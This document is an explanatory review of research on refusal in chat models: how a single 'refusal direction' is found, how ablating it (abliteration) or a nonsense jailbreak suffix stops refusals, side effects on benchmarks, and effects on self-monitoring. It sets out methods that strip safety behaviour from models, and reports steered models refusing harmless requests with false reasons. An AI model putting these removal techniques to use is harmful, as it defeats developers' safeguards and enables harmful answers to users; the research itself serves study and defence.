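# Refusal as a single direction, shallow safety training, and whether they interfere with a model's self-monitoring

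## How chat models learn to refuse, and what interference would mean

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Refusals usually respond to requests for help with something harmful, and they usually take the form of a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Refusal is the most visible result of safety training, the part of training meant to keep a model from doing harm.

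In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that erasing one direction from a chat model's internal activations stops most refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training changes a model's output mainly over the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. Safety training may therefore leave the rest of the model largely unchanged, including its capacity for self-monitoring, but this needs testing. Self-monitoring here means a model's use of information about its own internal state or behaviour, and the term doesn't imply that the model has experiences. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on how language models assess themselves, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) judged the effect of post-training on such abilities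 "not yet well-established".

### The residual stream and its directions

Chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running vector, called the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream carries each layer's output to later layers but does no processing itself. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

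A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a small network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

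Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are what the layers added. An activation is the value of the stream at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow of length 1 in that space. Many concepts appear to have their own direction, and the more strongly a concept is present, the further the activation extends along that direction. This distance is the dot product $u \cdot h$, calculated by multiplying the direction $u$ and the activation $h$ entry by entry and adding up the products. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.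 They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

The cosine of two directions measures how nearly they point the same way. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal directions, which are at right angles, and −1 for opposite directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so the space can hold far more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models use this room to store more concepts than they have dimensions.

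Orthogonality matters because of what happens when someone removes a direction. Removing direction $u$ from an activation $h$ means subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $u$, which leaves $h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$. The reading along some other direction $v$ then becomes

$$v \cdot h' = v \cdot h - (u \cdot h)(u \cdot v)$$

If $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal, the last term is zero and the reading along $v$ does not change. If their cosine is 0.3 and the activation had 10 units along $u$, the reading along $v$ drops by 3. Orthogonality is the best geometric reason to expect that a model can lose its refusal direction and keep everything else. But this argument covers only the removal itself. Later layers take the altered activation as input, and their nonlinear computations can carry the change into directions orthogonal to $u$.

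### What a linear probe shows

Researchers often train a linear probe to test whether an activation contains some piece of information. They collect activations from prompts that have a property (harmful requests, say) and from prompts that lack it, label them, and fit a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. If the probe sorts new activations correctly, the information was present in a form that a linear classifier can extract. A sensible check is to train the same probe on random labels, because if it can learn those too, its success on the real labels is weak evidence.

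A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that a model lacks the information, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe can recover structure that a linear one misses. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may never use the information it detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this by breaking a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into small component features and switching some of them off. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Switching off an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and switching off random features flipped 1%.

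Deleting the probe's direction and checking whether behaviour changes is therefore a better test than just reading information with the probe. But Barez and colleagues note that unchanged behaviour does not prove that the model did not use the information, since it may contain a second copy or have another route to the same answer. The same caution applies to any claim that removing refusal had no effect on some other ability.

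### How post-training teaches refusal

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and it learns to refuse mostly at this stage.

The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers pair prompts with example replies and adjust the model's weights to make each token of those replies more probable. For harmful prompts, the example reply is a refusal.

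Preference optimisation then works from comparisons. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model trains to score well with the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, needs a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a dispreferred reply $y_l$, and it minimises

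$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy, normally of the model as it was after SFT, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the dispreferred one, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. To teach refusal, developers pair a harmful prompt with a refusal as the preferred reply and a compliant answer as the dispreferred one. For a harmless prompt they swap the roles, which discourages needless refusals.

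Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can instill most of a model's refusal before DPO starts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a multilingual safety pipeline that drew its DPO pairs from the fine-tuned model's own answers. Most harmful prompts produced no pair, because after SFT the model never complied with them. Preference training on ordinary chat can even reduce refusal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on human votes from the Chatbot Arena website lowered one group of models' refusal rate by 9.1 percentage points, averaged over three sets of unsafe prompts.

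"Safety training" covers several procedures. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied SFT, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning and a preference method called ORPO to three models, and found that the choice of method changed how the models compute refusal. Some developers have also moved away from hard refusals. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score to get the reward, so an unsafe reply gets no reward and a partial, harmless answer can get a substantial one. The models in which Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction all predate this approach, so the finding may not carry over unchanged.

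### The inference under test

Interference occurs when training a model for one behaviour changes another capability, representation or report. The following argument concludes that safety training interferes little with self-monitoring.

1. Refusal is local. It depends on one direction in activation space, and the training behind it shows up mainly in the first tokens of a reply.
2. A local change leaves the model's other representations alone.
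3. Self-monitoring relies on those other representations, so it survives safety training.

Experiments that remove or add a refusal direction provide evidence about step 1, as do token-by-token comparisons between a safety-trained model and its counterpart without safety training. Evidence about step 2 comes from cosine similarities between refusal and other directions, probes run before and after an intervention, and tests of general ability. The conclusion in step 3 can be tested directly by checking whether models can predict their own refusals, detect tampering with their activations or describe themselves consistently. These tests could overturn the conclusion even if refusal turned out to be perfectly local.

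This argument depends on what "local" means, because neither finding measures how much training changed the model. A single direction is a narrow part of activation space, but it can be active at every layer and every token. Small adjustments to weights throughout the model may produce a change that appears only in the first few output tokens.

Claims about the effects of safety training usually rest on experiments that delete a refusal direction from a finished model. Deletion shows what the refusal signal does while the model runs, but it doesn't recreate the model that would have existed without safety training. Comparing a pre-trained model with its chat version doesn't isolate safety training either, because the two differ by everything done in post-training. Liu and colleagues cite one such comparison, on Llama 3. The two versions' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong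 ones about equally well, though the chat version was slightly less efficient at this relative to its skill at the task. If that difference is real, refusal training is only one of several possible causes. A clean test would be to train two models identically except for the safety data.

### Lost capability and suppressed report

Self-monitoring could look worse after safety training for two different reasons. Training may have damaged or destroyed the underlying computation (a lost capability), or the computation may still run without the model reporting its result (a suppressed report).

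A waiter serves milk that has gone off and says nothing. He may have a heavy cold and be unable to smell it, or he may smell it but stay quiet because the manager has told staff never to comment on the food. The guest cannot tell which. If the manager lifted the rule, a waiter who could smell the milk would warn the guest, but one with a cold would still say nothing.

To tell the cases apart in a model, one has to keep three objects of measurement separate:

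- An internal signal is information in the activations, which a probe can pick up whether or not the model uses it.
- A capability is what the model can do with that information under favourable conditions, for instance after a better prompt or some extra training.
- A spoken report is what the model says when someone asks.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that a model's activations can contain evidence of an alteration that its reports miss. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models, asked them whether anything had changed, and compared their answers with those from sham runs, where he had changed nothing. Across the main set of tests, the answers ranked a real alteration above a sham 50.07% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing. Yet linear probes on the activations distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in one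 model and 75% in another. A model fine-tuned for the task classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly.

The probes are weak evidence here because the experimenter put the disturbance into the activations, so it would be odd if a probe could not find it. The fine-tuned model is better evidence that a capability is within reach, but training may have created the link between the signal and the model's report instead of unblocking an existing one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) fits suppression more closely. It measured how strongly each layer of two models leaned towards "yes" after an artificial concept was added to the activations. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control runs, but later layers reduced it again. The middle layers therefore favoured the right answer without any extra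 training.

### Detection rate, sensitivity and criterion

Much of the evidence on self-monitoring comes from experiments like those in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Some trials add a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations (concept injection), while control trials add nothing. In each trial, the model has to say whether it detects an injected thought. The detection rate is the share of injection trials on which it says yes, and the false-positive rate is the same share for control trials. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that always says yes has a perfect detection rate.

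Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, or how well the observer separates signal from no signal:

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-positive rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5, and 31% becomes about −0.5. A $d'$ of 0 means the observer does no better than guessing. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes it as minus one half of the sum of the same two $z$ values, so a positive value means reluctance to say yes.

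Suppose a model answers yes on 69 of 100 injection trials and 31 of 100 control trials. Its $d'$ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0, and its criterion is 0. After further training, it answers yes on only 31 injection trials and 7 control trials. Since $z(0.07)$ is about −1.5, $d'$ is −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1.0, as before, but the criterion has risen from 0 to 1. The model still distinguishes injection trials from control trials equally well, and its detection rate has fallen by more than half because its threshold for answering yes is much higher. We would expect this pattern if training had suppressed the model's reports. A change in $d'$, however, would not by itself prove that the model had lost a capability, because $d'$ measures only the information that reaches the answer.

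The formula fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. Researchers therefore adjust such rates inwards, typically by about half a trial, which makes $d'$ depend on the number of trials. Ferrara's fine-tuned model has a $d'$ of 5.15, which is the adjusted value for a perfect score on 100 trials of each kind. Small control groups can also miss false positives. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* found none in 50 control trials of one model, but a model with a true rate of 2% would produce that result more than a third of the time.

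Dong and colleagues' results also give a reason to require both the detection rate and the false-positive rate when an experiment changes a model's activations. Their models had to decide whether a situation called for action, a task unrelated to introspection. Adding a direction to the activations shifted the criterion. Training models to imitate their own steered copies also shifted it, with no significant change in sensitivity. A refusal direction might well affect a model's answers about itself in the same way. If removing it raises the detection rate, the model may have regained access to something, or it may just have become readier to say yes. Telling these apart requires the false-positive rate.

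## The refusal direction and what removing it leaves unchanged

Arditi and colleagues tested the idea of a single refusal direction on 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They had first looked for a refusal circuit, the particular neurons and attention heads that produce a refusal, but found only a rough outline of one. A blog post previewing the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, describes the simpler hypothesis they turned to, that all sorts of harmful requests produce the same intermediate signal, something like "should refuse", which then triggers the refusal. If so, erasing the signal should stop a model from refusing, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

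### Finding the direction

For each model, the researchers took 128 harmful instructions from published safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests. They recorded the model's activations at the template tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. At that point the model has read the whole request and written nothing. For every layer and every template position, they averaged the activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

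$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This method, called difference-in-means, cancels whatever the two groups have in common and keeps whatever differs between them on average, including accidental differences. If the harmful instructions happened to mention computers more often, for example, $r$ would partly reflect that too.

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template positions, so the method gives 160 candidate vectors. To choose one, the researchers took another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and checked how probable the model made the tokens that usually open its refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They picked the vector whose removal lowered this probability most on harmful instructions, provided it met three conditions:

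- Adding the vector had to make refusal likely on harmless instructions.
- Removing it had to leave the next-token probabilities on harmless instructions almost unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) below 0.1.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because removing a later vector might simply block the words of a refusal.

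Under the KL condition, the researchers chose each vector partly because removing it did little on harmless prompts. The small side effects show only that a model has at least one vector whose removal stops refusals without doing much else. Removing other vectors that also stop refusals might do more damage. Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to extract the direction.

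### What directional ablation does to an activation

Directional ablation is the removal operation introduced earlier, applied here to the refusal direction. With $\hat{r}$ as the chosen vector scaled to length 1, an activation $x$ becomes

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

Suppose that, in two dimensions, $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a harmful prompt produces the activation $(5, 5)$. Its component along $\hat{r}$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$. Ablation subtracts $7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)$, which leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. If a harmless prompt produces $(2, 1)$, its component along $\hat{r}$ is 2, so ablation subtracts $(1.2, 1.6)$ and again leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The two activations differed only along $\hat{r}$, so later layers now receive the same input for both prompts. In a real model, two prompts also differ along many other directions, and ablation preserves the differences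 at right angles to $\hat{r}$.

The researchers applied this operation at every layer and every token position, so that no later layer could write the signal back in.

### Two tests of causation

The removal test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public safety benchmark. The researchers checked each reply for stock refusal phrases and had a separate classifier judge whether it was safe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe from 97% to 15%. A reply can be safe without being a refusal, as when the altered Llama-3 70B was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat and explained that it is round.

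For the addition test, the researchers added $r$ only at the layer it came from while the models responded to 100 harmless requests. The models refused many of them. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga because, it wrote, yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also declined to list some verbs in the present continuous, which it called "illegal and unethical". The added vector caused these refusals, and the reasons the model gave were false.

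Together, the two interventions support the claim that the direction causes refusal, whereas a linear probe could have shown only that the activations contain information about refusal. Removing the direction could stop refusals by damaging the model, since a model that produces gibberish doesn't refuse either, but damage would not explain why adding the same vector produces fluent refusals. Adding the vector could produce refusals because an unnaturally strong signal triggers a stock response that normally arises some other way, but then removing the vector should not stop ordinary refusals. The altered Llama-3 8B could still write out a refusal sentence when the prompt asked for that exact sentence, so removal did more than block certain words.

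A third piece of evidence comes from a jailbreak that changes only the prompt, not the model. The researchers found a string of nonsense text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. With the string attached, activations on harmful requests pointed along the refusal direction about as little as activations on harmless ones. A random string of the same length had no such effect. This test covered only one model and one string, but it shows the refusal signal disappearing along with the refusals.

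A model's instructions can also keep its answers safe after the direction is removed. Llama-2 models normally run with a system prompt, a standing instruction that tells them, among other things, to avoid harmful content. On a second benchmark, HarmBench, the altered Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests without this prompt and to only 4.4% with it. System prompts made no such difference to altered Qwen models, even when the prompt was Llama-2's. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found several refusal directions with a large common component, which complicates the picture of a single direction.

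### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues say it is unclear what their directions represent. They named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and it might represent harm, danger, or something people have no word for. Their method could hardly settle this, because the models refused the same instructions that were harmful. Gemma's remarks about yoga don't settle it either, because the vector may have caused a refusal for which the model then made up a reason, or it may have made the model represent yoga as harmful.

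To find out where the direction comes from, the researchers ran harmful and harmless prompts through four base models, which have had no post-training, and compared the activations with the refusal direction of the matching chat model. Activations from harmful prompts aligned with that direction much more than those from harmless prompts did. The researchers concluded that safety training had repurposed a representation the base models already had.

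Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, seem to disagree. They extracted a refusal direction separately from each base model and its post-trained version, and found that the two differed. By contrast, the directions that separate true statements from false ones were very similar before and after post-training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured a cosine of only 0.155 between the base and post-trained refusal directions of one model, OLMo-3.

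These findings can all be true. A base model may separate harmful from harmless prompts along the chat model's refusal direction even though, in the base model, the prompts differ most along another direction. Du and colleagues also found that the post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction worked poorly in the post-trained model. Post-training seems to have created a new control for refusal, partly from information the base model already had.

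### Side effects on standard benchmarks

Arditi and colleagues compared each model with its altered version on several benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, ARC contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. The table gives the percentage scores before and after removal for the largest model in each family and for Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell the most.

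| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
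| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 51.7 → 52.0 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Most changes on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are too small to distinguish from noise. But TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The average drop was about 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 on MMLU. If these changes were noise and the models were independent, the chance of all 13 scores falling would be 1 in 8,192.

The researchers attribute the drop on TruthfulQA to its questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the kinds of request that models refuse. In their example, the original Llama-3 8B was asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, and it rejected the premise. The altered version said that there was no definitive proof, then suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. The researchers' explanation is plausible, and the flat-Earth reply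 suggests that removal doesn't simply erase the relevant knowledge. But rejecting a false premise is part of honesty, so if they are right, removal affects more than the refusal of harmful requests. Of the four benchmarks in the table, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring honesty, and it is the only one on which every model got worse.

The researchers also measured cross-entropy loss, which is how poorly a model predicts each next token of a text on average, before and after removal. On web text the loss barely changed, going from 1.862 to 1.872 in Yi 34B. On replies that the original Yi 34B had written to harmless requests, it rose by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.259. Most of the other models showed smaller increases. This suggests that removal left the models' general ability to predict text nearly intact but slightly changed how they respond to harmless requests.

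### Newer models and other ways of removing refusal

Some later results agree with the original benchmarks. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1 8B kept its performance on MMLU, ARC and text prediction without its refusal direction. But the side effects depend on the removal method. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) compared several automated tools for "abliteration", the informal name for deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights. One tool lowered Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score by 18.81 points, to 52.08%. The same model scored 72.40% with a different tool, so losing refusal alone cannot have caused the drop.

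*Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) offers a possible cause. The plain difference-in-means vector overlapped with directions for coding, logic and mathematics, and removing the vector suppressed those directions nearly as strongly as it suppressed refusal. The overlaps may reflect accidental differences that difference-in-means cannot filter out.

Removing refusal directions has larger side effects in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, removed them from four such models. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and performance on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by a relative 5–30%. One likely reason is that these models can decide to refuse partway through the chain of thought, not only at the boundary between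 request and reply. The claim that removal barely affects general ability therefore holds best for the kind of chat model that was standard in 2024.

### What the benchmarks cannot show

None of these benchmarks measures self-monitoring. A model can answer an MMLU question about law or physics without using any information about its own state, so its score could stay the same even if it lost all access to that information.

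Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence is justified. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, but one states 80% confidence every time and the other 99%. They get the same score, although the second is badly overconfident. If removing the refusal direction made a well-calibrated model overconfident, MMLU accuracy would not show the change.

Arditi and colleagues ran their main benchmarks without the chat template, following the practice of a public leaderboard at the time. The scores would therefore not show any side effects of removing the refusal direction that arise only in a chat, which is where models normally report on themselves.

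Good benchmark scores show that removing the refusal direction preserves the general abilities that self-monitoring would need, such as reading a question and following an argument, but they do not show whether self-monitoring itself survives.

### Confidence and moral judgement after removal

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) measured stated confidence on a task that never provokes refusals. Two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, predicted whether stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall in the coming week, using identical briefings before and after removal. Across 21,600 decisions, the altered versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. When the models had to argue against their own decisions, both altered versions used fewer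 words expressing uncertainty.

No version could predict the market, so Qwen became more confident without becoming more accurate. The study did not fully test calibration, which would mean checking whether predictions with higher confidence come true more often. Fafuła also compared the altered models only with the originals, and not with a version that had a random direction removed, so we can't tell whether the shift came from removing refusal specifically or would follow from removing any direction.

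Reblitz-Richardson did use random directions for comparison, in a test of moral judgement. The models chose between answers to 48 moral scenarios, and separate probes checked whether their activations still contained moral information. Removing the refusal direction barely changed OLMo-3's accuracy, which went from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 75% (36 correct answers) to 60.4% (29), while removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. The probes scored 100% before and after removal in both models.

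In Llama, a probe could still detect the moral information, but the model used it less effectively. A probe can also score 100% both before and after the refusal direction is removed despite a partial loss, because the signal may weaken considerably before the probe makes its first mistake. The two models differ enough that finding no loss in one is weak evidence about another.

### Self-reports after removal

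In one example, Arditi and colleagues showed the original and altered versions of Llama-3 8B five requests, some of them harmful, and asked which they would accept. The altered version said it would reject the same three as the original, although it complied with nearly all harmful requests in the main test. Its reasons made little sense. For instance, it said it would not explain how to make a petrol bomb because this was "not a request for a creative response". The model's self-description apparently stayed the same while its behaviour changed, but one example cannot establish a pattern.

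Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim studied self-reports on a larger scale in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026). They began a model's reply to a harmful request with text the model had not generated, called a prefill, and let the model continue from there. Then they asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A model that can detect the prefill should label its ordinary replies as intended and the prefilled ones as unintended. Qwen3-14B labelled 86.8% of its ordinary replies and 12.7% of the prefilled ones as intended, a gap of 74.1 percentage points.

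Removing the refusal direction shrank that gap to 0.2 points. In all six altered models, the gap ended within 6 points of zero, while MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1% of its original level. Qwen3-14B's $d'$ fell from about 2.3 to about 0, so a change of criterion alone cannot explain the result. This appears to be a large loss of self-monitoring that was not reflected in MMLU accuracy.

There are reasons to doubt that reading. In Qwen3-14B, removing a random direction narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did. The effect was more specific in Gemma-3-27B, where removing random directions left an average gap of 17.6 points and removing the refusal direction left 2.4. It is also unclear how much self-monitoring the models were doing before the removal. When the prefill was harmless text unrelated to the request, Qwen3-14B showed almost no gap even with nothing removed.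 It had probably been disowning prefills because they were harmful, and it showed little sign of recognising that it hadn't written them. The Gemma models did disown harmless prefills, so their answers are better evidence of self-monitoring.

Removing the refusal direction may also change the correct answer to the question. Before removal, the model would have refused without the prefill, so a harmful reply was out of character. Afterwards, it would often have given such a reply anyway, so "yes, I meant to say that" becomes a fair description of its behaviour. The gap could therefore close even in a model that monitors itself well. Concept injection avoids this problem, because removing the refusal direction does not change whether the experimenter injected a concept.

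## How many refusal directions there are, and when two directions are independent

Arditi and colleagues picked one vector per model from a list of candidates. They showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not whether other directions would work as well. Researchers have since found that several directions can each switch off the same refusals, and that refusals given for different reasons have different directions. The second finding matters most for self-monitoring, because models also refuse requests that exceed their knowledge or abilities, and they need some information about themselves to do this well.

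### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained refusal directions instead of calculating them from averages. They froze the model and used gradient descent to adjust an initially random vector towards three goals: removing the vector should stop refusals, adding it should cause them, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. Arditi and colleagues had used much the same goals to choose among candidate directions.

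The third goal reduced the side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1% on TruthfulQA normally, 52.8% without its difference-in-means direction, and 56.7% without the trained one, although both removals stopped refusals about equally well. On average, removing the trained directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less. So part of the loss that Arditi and colleagues saw came from their choice of vector. But all seven models still lost at least 1.8 points, so some of the loss may come from removing refusal itself.

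The researchers then looked for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction that one can make by mixing a few basis directions in amounts of zero or more:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \text{ without the zero vector}$$

If two basis directions are at right angles, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It includes $b_1$, $b_2$ and the mixture $0.6\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$, but not $b_1 - b_2$. The definition excludes negative coefficients because subtracting a refusal direction weakens refusal, which could cancel the effect of adding another.

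Every direction in the cone has to control refusal, not just the basis directions. So at each training step, the algorithm draws random directions from the cone, scores them and the basis directions on the three goals, and adjusts the basis to improve the scores. It then makes the basis directions orthogonal again, because they could otherwise become nearly identical.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and removing them one at a time. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models, so the claim that every direction in a cone controls refusal holds only roughly for larger cones. Bigger models may have room for more refusal directions because their activations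 have more dimensions (5,120 in Qwen 2.5 14B, against 1,536 in the 1.5B version).

Different directions in a cone also seem to have slightly different effects. In Gemma 2 2B, trying several directions on each prompt and keeping the most successful one worked better than the same number of random retries with a single direction, as long as the number of tries was small.

### When one direction is enough

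Even when refusal directions form a five-dimensional cone, removing any one of them may be enough to stop refusals. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured how control improved as they went from one direction to five. In Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one direction controlled refusals of harmful requests nearly as well as a larger set. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well.

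Removing one direction is not enough to suppress refusal in some newer reasoning models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) trained a nonlinear classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their activations, then found the directions along which the classifier's output changed fastest. He edited Qwen 3 models to remove the top one, three or five of these directions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer after each edit, and after removing the difference-in-means direction for comparison.

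| Model | Difference-in-means | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models, so the gains are not just due to general damage. The top direction still mattered most, and removing only the others was much less effective. But when Winninger added the third, fourth or fifth direction to the 8B model's activations, the model did not clearly start refusing harmless requests. These directions therefore meet only half of the test that Arditi and colleagues set.

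After Winninger removed all five directions, the 14B model still refused most of the requests it had refused before. He took the directions from the last token of the prompt, so his method may have missed refusals that begin later, in the chain of thought. His result is a reason not to assume that the single-direction finding holds for larger reasoning models.

The number of refusal directions also depends on the search method, so there is probably no single correct count. Wollschläger and colleagues required the basis directions to be orthogonal. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) dropped that requirement and found several directions in Llama-2 7B and Qwen 14B that point nearly the same way. To explain this, the paper proposes that refusal may lie along a curved surface, which orthogonal directions describe poorly.

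### Refusals for different reasons

Most of this work treats refusal as a response to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories, several of which have little to do with harm. "Incomplete" requests leave out necessary information, and "indeterminate" ones have no definite answer. "Unsupported" requests need an ability the model lacks, such as listening to a recording, and "humanizing" requests treat the model as a person with a body or a past. To refuse the last two kinds, a model needs some information about what it is and what it can do.

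The researchers calculated a difference-in-means direction for each category in Gemma 2 9B. Two directions from separate samples of the same category had a cosine of about 0.95 or more, so the method is stable. Cosines between directions for different categories varied widely. Hate speech and help with crime had a cosine of 0.92, while the main safety direction had a cosine of 0.23 with humanizing requests and 0.30 with unsupported ones.

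These low figures may understate the overlap. A second safety direction, from the same dataset as the humanizing and unsupported requests, had cosines of 0.59 and 0.69 with the directions for those requests. But prompts from one dataset tend to share a style, which difference-in-means does not filter out, so these higher figures may overstate the overlap. It is unclear which pair is more accurate.

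Despite the different angles, the 11 directions had much the same effect when the researchers added them to Gemma's activations. They used 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that it normally refused half of each group. The hate speech direction at strength 30 raised refusals to 98% of the first group and 65% of the second. The humanizing direction needed twice the strength to reach similar rates, 100% and 66%. Both directions had about the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and needlessly refusing harmless ones. At high strengths, nearly every direction made Gemma refuse almost everything.

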